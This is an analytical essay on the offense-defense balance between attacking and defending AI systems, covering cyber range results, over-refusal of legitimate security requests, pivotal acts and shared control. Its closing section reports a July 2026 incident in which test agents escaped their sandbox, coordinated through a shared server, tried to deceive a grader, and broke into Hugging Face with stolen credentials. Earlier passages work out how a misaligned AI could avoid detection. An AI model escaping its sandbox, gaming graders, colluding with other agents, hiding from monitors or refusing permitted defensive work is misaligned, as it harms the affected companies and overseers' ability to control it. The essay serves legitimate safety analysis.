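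Suppose defenders spread a budget D evenly over n targets, so each gets D/n, and an attacker must outspend the local defense by a factor b to break through. An attacker with budget A that concentrates on one target wins if A is more than bD/n. To prevent this, the defenders need a budget of at least

D = nA/b.

Armies have long used three to one as a rule of thumb for b, because troops behind cover are harder to beat than troops in the open. To protect 30 targets, defenders with this advantage still need ten times the attacker's budget.

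Defenders may be able to manage with less, because not every target deserves equal protection. If losing a power station would do 20 times as much harm as losing a warehouse, and the station's defenses cut an attacker's chance of success to 5%, then attacking the station would do no more expected harm than attacking an unguarded warehouse. The defenders can then leave the warehouse unguarded, unless an attacker could use its network to get into the station.

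AI defenders can also move between targets quickly. Soldiers take days to reach another front, but a company can move computing power to a network under attack within seconds, so one reserve can serve all 30 targets and the division by n matters much less. This works only if somebody notices the attack in time. An attacker that strikes everywhere at once also forces the reserve to split up, although the attacker has to split its own forces too.

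### When both sides invest more

With AI, both attackers and defenders can do more, including searching for more software flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that when both sides increase their investment together, the balance often shifts toward the attacker at first, then toward the defender.

Their model of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and which flaws each finds is random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws, for A and D up to N, is

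A × (N − D)/N.

The table shows what happens with 1,000 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws the defender has overlooked. As the tools keep improving, the defender finds so many flaws that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern for invasions, where an army with too few troops leaves gaps in its line and one with enough can hold the whole border. Their example is France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

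As both sides invest more, the advantage goes first to the attacker and later to the defender if fully covering a point stops attacks there, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can exploit gaps before that, and an attack fails overall if it fails everywhere. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to cover every point. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it half the time, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors lead to 5 hits, and 100 against 100 lead to 50. More investment on both sides then keeps favoring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and deceptive messages for later work, so their result doesn't show that defense always wins in the end.

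Even for software, the favorable phase may come very late if the attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose each side has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw among the 1,000. On average, the attacker will find about ten that the defender missed, and it will almost certainly find at least one. If each side's chance of finding a given flaw rises to 99.9%, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding one that the defender missed, and at 99.99% it has about a 10% chance. These probabilities are nearly the same as for 1,000 targets, because the defender again has to succeed 1,000 times.

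The model also assumes that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it and that nobody adds new ones. Repairs often take weeks or months, and programmers keep writing new code. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that defenders will eventually find every discoverable vulnerability, but which ones they can discover depends on how capable their AI models are. If those models can recognize only 900 of the 1,000 flaws, more searching will not find the other 100, and a more capable attacker can exploit them. When Mozilla used a new AI model on Firefox, it found far more flaws than the previous one had, which suggests that defenders had not come close to finding them all.

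The model is too pessimistic in assuming that the two sides find flaws independently, because similar tools tend to find the same ones. If attacker and defender each find 100 flaws at random, the defender misses about 90 of the attacker's, but it misses only 20 if they have 80 in common. Similarity between AI models makes them poor monitors of one another, but here it helps the defender. A superintelligence might still search in ways that no defender's model does.

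Software makes defense easier because defenders can copy a repair to every system that needs it. If 1,000 companies depend on the same ten programs, defenders have to keep those ten secure. If they have a 99.9% chance of securing each program, they have about a 99% chance of securing all ten. The companies still have separate passwords, settings and employees, so defenders have more than ten things to protect.

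### Whether losing one domain would be enough

A 2025 argument, the "single domain theorem", applies weakest-link reasoning to whole domains such as hacking, biology and persuasion. If the attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defense fails however strong it is elsewhere. This is an argument against the common hope that many imperfect layers of defense will together stop attacks that a single layer would miss.

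The theorem is true, but mainly because the phrase "enough for a takeover" already contains the conclusion. Whether any domain meets that condition is an open question. A loss is most likely to be enough for a takeover if it gives the attacker lasting control or leaves people unable to recover.

Losing control of the world's computers would be a disaster, but people can disconnect machines, erase them and restore backups, as they did on a small scale after Slammer. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* points out that predicted global catastrophes in cyberspace have not happened. But that record mostly reflects human attackers. Criminals often find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in, and states have reasons for restraint that a misaligned AI might not have. Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025)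 observes that the cyber domain touches nearly all systems and aspects of society. The more factories, laboratories and weapons run without people, the more a victory in software alone would be worth. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes autonomous cyberweapons as a credible path to catastrophe and proposes, among other measures, fallbacks that work without computers. Such fallbacks would make a loss in software easier to reverse.

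Biology is the most worrying domain by this test, since nobody can reverse a death. A sufficiently deadly pandemic could leave people unable to resist anything that followed. But an AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips would harm itself by releasing one, so it would have reason to wait until machines could do this work, or to threaten an attack rather than carry one out.

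Biological defense is also less of a weakest-link problem than it seems. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, fully protecting a little over 80% of the population at random is enough to make the disease die out. Partial measures also add up, as in Buterin's estimate. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* expresses hope that early detection, air sanitation and rapid vaccines can nearly eliminate pandemics. Its broader argument is weaker. It infers that defense dominates from the fact that most times and places have been peaceful, but that peace often rests on deterrence, which may not work on an AI. An attacker could also start outbreaks of many diseases at once, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*, and defenders would have to protect enough people against each one.

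An attacker that relies on persuasion only has to convince enough people with the right powers. Suppose 100 officials could each give an AI some power that nobody can take back, and each has a 99% chance of resisting its arguments. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them resist is only 37%. If every such decision needs two officials, and the 100 work in 50 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one official in every pair resists is 99.5%. Requiring a second official takes fewer resources than most defenses in any domain, but an argument that persuades one official may well persuade the other. Persuasion is most dangerous when it leads to a decision that people can't undo, because deceived voters can otherwise change their minds later.

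Physical infrastructure is easier to attack when software controls it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* (2026) expects AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack focused on industrial systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

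Recovery from such an attack depends largely on spare parts. People can live through a blackout of a few days, but large transformers can take a year or more to replace, and few cities could go that long without power. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* suggests making more transformers in advance and using batteries and local generation to make homes less dependent on the grid.

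Many routes to a takeover run through several of these domains. An AI might have to break into a company, deceive its staff, obtain equipment and keep it all secret until it was ready. This partly reverses the attacker's advantage, because defenders can stop the whole plan by blocking any one step. If a plan has ten steps and defenders have an even chance of stopping each, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. An attacker with 1,000 independent plans still has a 62% chance that at least one works, but if each plan has 20 steps, the chance is only 0.1%. Defenders therefore gain a great deal by making every route longer, and the single domain theorem is most worrying where a short route exists.

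### The attacker's need to stay hidden

Defenders don't have to block a step if they can detect it. If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have an independent 1% chance of detecting each one, the attacker goes undetected 72% of the time (0.99³²). This falls to 19% if the chance per step is 5%, and to 3% if it is 10%. Modest improvements in detection therefore matter a lot in a long attack.

How much a single detection harms an attacker depends on what the attacker has to lose. A criminal group that defenders catch in one network can try another. If it attacks ten networks and has a 19% chance of staying hidden in each, it has an 88% chance of getting through at least one unseen. An AI that its developer would shut down after the first discovery has to stay hidden in all ten, which has a less than one in ten million chance of happening. This gives defenders an advantage against a misaligned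 AI that still depends on people's trust, but they lose it once the AI has copies that nobody can switch off.

The chances of detection at each step may also be far from independent, for example if the attacker can practice all 32 steps against a copy of the defenders' monitoring software.

The number 32 comes from The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which AISI compared open-weight and closed models. The attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had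 completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10.

These results measure how well models attack when nobody is watching or responding. The models start with access to the network, and triggering an alarm has no consequences. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step and always stopped the attack when they did, a model that now finishes 60% of its attempts would finish about 12%. This is only a guess, since a model might act more cautiously if alarms mattered. The Last Ones does not test whether models can avoid detection, how much doing so would slow them down, or whether they could keep their access while defenders changed passwords and disconnected machines.

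AISI has since built harder networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

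The typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try 1,000 similar networks for about $168,000, which supports the worry that AI will remove the labor bottleneck. However, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the software lacked recent patches, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an intrusion. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

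*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) did add active defenders. It tested an AI attacker on simulated networks, first alone and then against AI agents that strengthened the machines' security, looked for intruders and responded to them. The experiment tried placing one defending agent at a critical point in the network, one on every machine, or one in charge of all machines at once. With the most effective arrangement, the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines. On a military-style network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there were no defenders and none when there were. The defenders did worse on a company network, where the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines but still got in.

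This is the most direct evidence here that defending AI can stop an equally capable attacker from exploiting its choice of target. But conditions favored the defenders. They controlled the machines from the start, and in the tests on 6 and 30 machines the attacker had only an hour, while a real attacker might wait months. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, so independent replications would be useful. The arrangement with one agent in charge of every machine also requires trusting that agent with all of them, and if it were misaligned, an attacker could compromise every machine through it.

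Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. It was a poor attacker, but as a defender it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on several networks, which suggests that defenders who prepare in advance can sometimes manage without a model as capable as the attacker's. It failed on the company network, though. It noticed the intruder ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't replace stolen passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

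Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI will increasingly give defenders the advantage in detection, even if attackers benefit first. The smaller model's failure shows that detection alone is not enough. If an attacking AI takes two minutes per step, a defender that spots it at the tenth step has 22 steps, or 44 minutes, left to act, so a system that has to wait until morning for permission to disconnect a server will be too late.

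## What defending AI is permitted to do

An attacking AI can act without permission and use stolen money and other people's computers. An aligned defender works for people who have to obey the law, so it acts more slowly, can't use some of its abilities, and can't enter many of the places where the attacker operates.

### Waiting for approval

Human approval can stop an AI's mistakes, including deliberate ones. Whether it is worth the delay depends on what the AI wants to do. Suppose an attack will be over before anyone can answer, and the AI could stop it by acting now. Let L be the harm the attack would do, C the harm of acting on a false alarm, and p the chance that the alarm is real. Acting immediately is better on average if

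p > C / (C + L).

If disconnecting a hospital's booking system for an hour would do one-fiftieth as much harm as an attack, the AI should do it whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. If the only remedy is shutting down a regional power grid, which would do twice as much harm as the attack, it should act only if the chance is above 67%. Owners can therefore let the AI take small, reversible steps alone and require approval for drastic ones. However, an attacker could set off false alarms until the owner tires of the interruptions and takes the AI's powers away.

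Approval also takes up people's time. If an AI requests approval for 1,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take more than eight hours. Someone with that workload will probably start approving requests without thinking, and the reviews will then add delay without providing protection. Automatic answers are no better, since in AISI's tests Astra sometimes treated an automatic answer as permission to attack.

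Competition makes it tempting to stop requiring approval altogether. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes a hypothetical war in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Leaders expect certain defeat if they don't give their AIs more autonomy, and a 10% chance of losing control of the AIs if they do. He thinks they may take the risk. With these numbers, that makes sense only if losing control is less than ten times as bad as losing the war. Losing control would be far worse than that if it killed everyone, but leaders who expect to die after a defeat may not see much difference.

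### Refusals and the alignment tax

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help criminals, and defenders make many requests that look like these. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 34.3% for analyzing malware and 43.8% for hardening a system (closing its weak points).

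Telling the model that the work was authorized seemed to make it more likely to refuse. It refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This makes some sense, because criminals also claim to be authorized. But people usually describe an automated defender's role in its instructions, which may make refusals more likely, and it may have no human at hand to reword a request.

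The three models in the study date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models. But safeguards still blocked defenders' requests during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Vetting customers in advance, as Anthropic does, is better than trusting a claim in a prompt.

Refusals are part of the alignment tax, which is what is lost by making an AI aligned and keeping it aligned. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the loss of capability as the drop in a model's score on a test of general ability after safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues.

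Safety training can make a model much worse at reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) trained an open-weight reasoning model on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. When the examples included long reasoning, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8%, and the model's average score on math and science tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3%. When the examples were short, fixed refusals, harmful answers almost disappeared, but the test score fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before its reasoning training.

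Newer methods avoid most of this loss. At each step of training, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes to the model's weights, one that would improve safety and one that would improve reasoning. If they conflict, the method removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. With small steps, this should prevent nearly all the damage to reasoning. One model's average score rose from 73.4% to 73.8% after the training, and a smaller model's fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports only a marginal loss from adding synthetic text about AI to a model's first stage of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

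However, safety training made the smaller model in Sun's study refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from about 5% to 48%, or to 22% when the training included harmless requests of this kind. Defenders often make such requests, so a model can keep its full score in mathematics and still become much less useful for defense.

These studies measure the alignment tax of making today's models refuse harmful requests. Nobody has measured the tax of making a superintelligence pursue what people intend, because nobody knows how to do that. The tax also includes computing power and time. If monitoring makes a defender 20% more expensive to run, the same budget pays for 17% fewer copies. If a careful developer tests its model for three months and a reckless one skips the tests, the careful developer falls another three months behind.

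### An AI on someone else's servers

Aligned AI has to respect property and borders because its owners do. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), the source of the single domain theorem, makes this point and describes five legal forms that a defending AI could take, based on the organizations that now deal with human attackers. The classification is rough and isn't legal research, but it shows where the gaps are. The table applies it to a rogue AI that runs on a company's servers in another country.

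| Legal form | Usual powers | What it could do about the rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protects its clients' own systems | Block traffic from the servers and warn their owner |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers inside their own country | Ask the other country's police for help |
| Army | Acts against foreign opponents under the law of war | Disable the servers, at the risk of starting a war |
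| Security service | Works in secret, sometimes outside local law | Sabotage the servers, with a similar risk if anyone finds out |
| Sovereign | Runs a state, or closely advises its leader, within the constitution | Order any of these steps or negotiate with the other government |

Only the army, the security service and the sovereign could stop the AI without foreign help, and any of them might cause a conflict between states by doing so. Shutting the AI down is much easier if the servers' owner agrees, because then even a security company can do it. But the owner may not believe that the AI is dangerous, or may want it to take power. The police also have to wait until the AI breaks a law, and by then it might have gained a great deal of influence through persuasion.

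Police have removed malicious software from other people's computers, but slowly. In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were breaking into servers running its Exchange email software. About six weeks later, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed the hackers' backdoors from hundreds of American computers. Cooperation between countries can take much longer. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for digital records.

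Lawful defenders have advantages that a rogue AI lacks. otto.barten and Martin mention money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and help from the authorities. A cloud company can switch off a server it rents out, and a software maker can send a repair to millions of customers, while a rogue AI has to get such access by theft or deception. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, and then used the network itself to remove the malware. The operation took about two years to prepare. These advantages are therefore greatest against an attacker that needs months to build up its strength, and they may be of little use against one that needs only hours.

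A defending AI could break the law, but otto.barten and Martin expect a public backlash that grows with the AI's power. In the extreme case, the AI would have to take over the world to keep operating even slightly outside the law.

### Why good AIs might still lose

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes argues that restrictions like these could decide the outcome. He warns that even if some people have good, powerful artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs that can do most of the mental work that people can, these may fail to stop others that are out of control. Attacking may be easier than defending, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what is necessary. Defense may also require preventing bad AGIs from existing at all, which is much more aggressive than guarding a network.

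Distrust is a problem even if the good AGI has no faults. Its owner can't be sure that it is good, and a misaligned AGI could ask for the same powers and give equally convincing reasons. Refusing those powers may be sensible for each owner, but if every owner refuses, everyone may be left without a defense.

Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He sees only drastic options left: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, or building an enormous defense system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks all three are unlikely to happen, because it is hard to build an AGI that is both safe and powerful enough, responsible people are reluctant to use one aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

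Byrnes's case is strongest for a sudden attack. If an attack takes months, frightened governments can change the rules, as Barak points out they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, notes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that Byrnes concentrates on early attacks by misaligned AGIs, especially attempts to start a nuclear war before society has strengthened its defenses. Herd thinks such attacks are less likely because he expects developers to succeed in making AGIs follow instructions.

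Herd worries more about many people having obedient AGIs. Any of them could tell their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over, and he thinks whoever attacks first will probably win. The danger grows with the number of people in control. If each has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 40% over ten years with five people, and 63% in the first year alone with a hundred. Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of such AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely.

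### The dilemma of delegated power

People could remove restrictions that make defensive AIs lose, but an AI strong enough to stop every rival is strong enough to take over. Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, gives the example of an AI that guards his home. It can't wait for attacks, because another AI could cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. He argues that to be really safe, it would have to monitor and control a huge part of the world, perhaps all of it. A battery and a second computer elsewhere would deal with both attacks, so he exaggerates what ordinary threats require. But a superintelligence could invent new kinds of attack, so it is hard to say how much control a defender would need against one.

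Suppose attackers would defeat a restricted defender 20% of the time and an unrestricted one 5% of the time. Let m be the chance that the defender is misaligned, and assume that a misaligned defender takes over if it has no restrictions but can do no harm if it has them. The risk of disaster without restrictions is then

m + (1 − m) × 5%.

This is below 20% only if m is less than about 16%. The weaker audit in an earlier example resulted in an 8.6% chance of misalignment, which would be low enough to justify removing the restrictions.

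But the calculation leaves out the risk posed by the AI's owner. An aligned AI that can stop every rival also gives whoever commands it power that nobody can check. If there is also a 10% chance that the owner would abuse this power, the chance of having a misaligned defender, an abusive owner, or both rises to about 18%, and keeping the restrictions becomes the better choice. Better alignment does not reduce this second danger, because an AI that reliably does what its owner intends would also help the owner seize power.

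### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thinks people have to accept the danger of a very powerful defender and use it once. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the first group with an aligned AGI must carry out a pivotal act, a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, but chose it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would need.

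Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the leading AI developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He also argues that no "weak pivotal act" exists, meaning that an AI that is safe because it can't do much also can't stop a rival company from building a dangerous system six months later. An AI that could stop the rival would therefore have to be capable of killing everyone, and its builders would have to make sure on the first attempt that it didn't.

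Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objects in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that the arguments for such a plan are flawed and that the plan harms any institution that adopts it. If rivals and governments learn that a company intends to shut down all other AGI projects, they have a reason to race against it, seize its AI or attack first.

*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the idea against more general doubts, such as that heroism never makes a big difference or that nobody has performed a pivotal act before. People can't use these rules of thumb to recognize an exception, and AGI would be new in world history. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a pivotal act is impossible, but it doesn't address the harm that planning one could do.

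Herd expects AI progress to be gradual, in which case a pivotal act would rely on ordinary methods. The AI would break into other projects' software to sabotage them, and its owners would then need elaborate surveillance to prevent new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war. A commenter thought Herd was contradicting himself, because if the first attacker usually wins, a pivotal act should be feasible too. Herd agreed that an attack and a pivotal act need the same abilities but thought that decent people would hesitate longer, so the worst person would probably act first.

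### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks would rather spread the power among many AIs. He calls his proposal an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up some of their power in return for protection. He models it on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which group members join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. Cooperating AIs, with human help, would do the same to an AI that sought too much power. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical basis for this cooperation early, because safety is hard to add to a system later, as it was with the internet.

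He raises several objections to his own idea. A Leviathan works only if no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and power is often very unequal. Suppose one AI has 40% of the total power and three others have 20% each. The three can outweigh it together, but if one of them stays out, the sides are equal. If the strongest AI has 55%, the others can't outweigh it even if they all join.

The AIs could also turn their alliance against humans. Hendrycks therefore says the Leviathan must depend on people, as some corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. But he admits humans have little to offer advanced AIs. Developers could design AIs that function properly only if humans do well, but he expects evolutionary pressure to work against this, because AIs that don't need people would be more efficient. His textbook, the AI Safety Book, adds that the relationship must be transparent.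 Hendrycks still considers a group of AIs with different goals less risky than a single powerful one. This is plausible if the goals really are different, but those of AIs built on the same base model may not be.

### Limited powers and shared control

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many actions by different people and institutions could achieve what others expect from a single pivotal act. This approach requires more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. According to one commenter's summary of the debate, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would also involve steps that are politically unacceptable today. He may be right, but laws and treaties can make some of these steps acceptable before anyone needs to take them.

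One option is to give defending AIs emergency powers agreed in advance. American stock exchanges already have a simple version of this. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified. Similarly, cloud companies could agree by contract to isolate a server for an hour when an authorized defender reports a rogue AI on it, and a human judge could then decide what happens next. Countries could make similar agreements for servers across their borders.

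Powers like these are safer than general freedom to act because they are narrow, reversible and temporary. But an attacker that knows the rules can stay just below the threshold for a response or trigger one on purpose. A government might also keep extending its emergency powers, so these powers should expire unless another body renews them.

People can also divide the authority among several defenders that check each other. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned defender always votes for harmful actions and against necessary ones. The table shows the chance of approving a harmful action and the chance of blocking a necessary one, depending on how many of the five must approve.

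| Approvals needed | A harmful action goes ahead | The defenders block a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a majority keeps both errors rare. If one-fifth of each defender's risk came from a flaw they all shared, the chance of each error would be about 2.4%, still much better than relying on one defender. But votes take time and the defenders might collude, so it may be better to require fewer approvals for isolating a server than for damaging one.

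The remaining possibility is to stop people from building dangerous systems, so that defenders never have to fight them. otto.barten and Martin point out that governments with enough political support can already block an AI project before it is finished, without any help from AI. Blocking a project takes far more ordinary powers than hunting a rogue AI, because inspectors can find and enter a large data center but might never find every copy of a program that has spread to thousands of computers. Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits.

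Yudkowsky objects that an agreement among the leading developers would only delay AGI. Chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build it unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it matters less if the purpose is to give defenders a few more years to repair software, stockpile equipment and agree on emergency powers. Even a temporary agreement needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to sign, because foreign inspectors would have no right to enter its data centers.

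## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to work out what the agents had done, so the case is a rare example of defensive AI being used against a real attack by other AI.

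### The evaluation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a target program. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a shared internal server that ran Artifactory.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI notes in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its internal tests. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that couldn't succeed as intended, and had the budget to run for days, looked for other ways to pass.

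*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and later discovered that some training tasks had rewarded cheating.

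OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without two protections that OpenAI gives its customers: instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research tests like this one.

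### From a note to an intrusion

The behavior had started two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the Artifactory server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use caused the server to fail. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of the server, which it replaced on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

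The table shows what they did next. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which come from Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date | Main events | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Agents take over another company's program on the cloud service Modal and use it as a base | 3,779 |
| 10 July | One agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them | 1,135 |
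| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands there | 7,677 |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access and download private data | 3,892 |
| 13 July | Agents copy private code, and Hugging Face shuts them out | 1,130 |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

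### What the agents did as a group

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. On the evening of 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages on the new Artifactory server and used it to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. OpenAI did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a grader would check their records and fail any agent that had not used that flaw. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader.

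The agents organized this work quite well. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of theirs to others. Recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. The agents also agreed on who owned a job and who could veto it, though one allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes.

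The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system analyze 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it. The same analysis found that 89 were searching for solutions to copy, which OpenAI emphasizes more. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This suggests that the agents wanted a passing score rather than power. Even so, 66 of the 100 also wanted credentials or shared infrastructure, which would be useful for many purposes. Russell's coffee robot similarly disables its off switch because staying on helps it fetch the coffee.

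About 700 agents took part in the attack. The others worked on different ways to deceive the grader or helped each other with their tasks. Many of them had little chance to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined.

Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and did not take part. Another declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

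No agent is known to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found three to six that considered it. Some of these thought it was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board, whose readers were other agents. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 0.5% chance of alerting a person, at least one would almost certainly have done so. The lack of any known report is discouraging for Drexler's hope that a single honest AI will expose the rest, although he would not have recommended this arrangement. Most of the agents were copies of one model, they could talk freely, and nobody had given them a way to report or a reward for doing so.

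### How people found out

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system linked several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, after they had spent the weekend moving through its servers. It has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that slow alerting had delayed its response.

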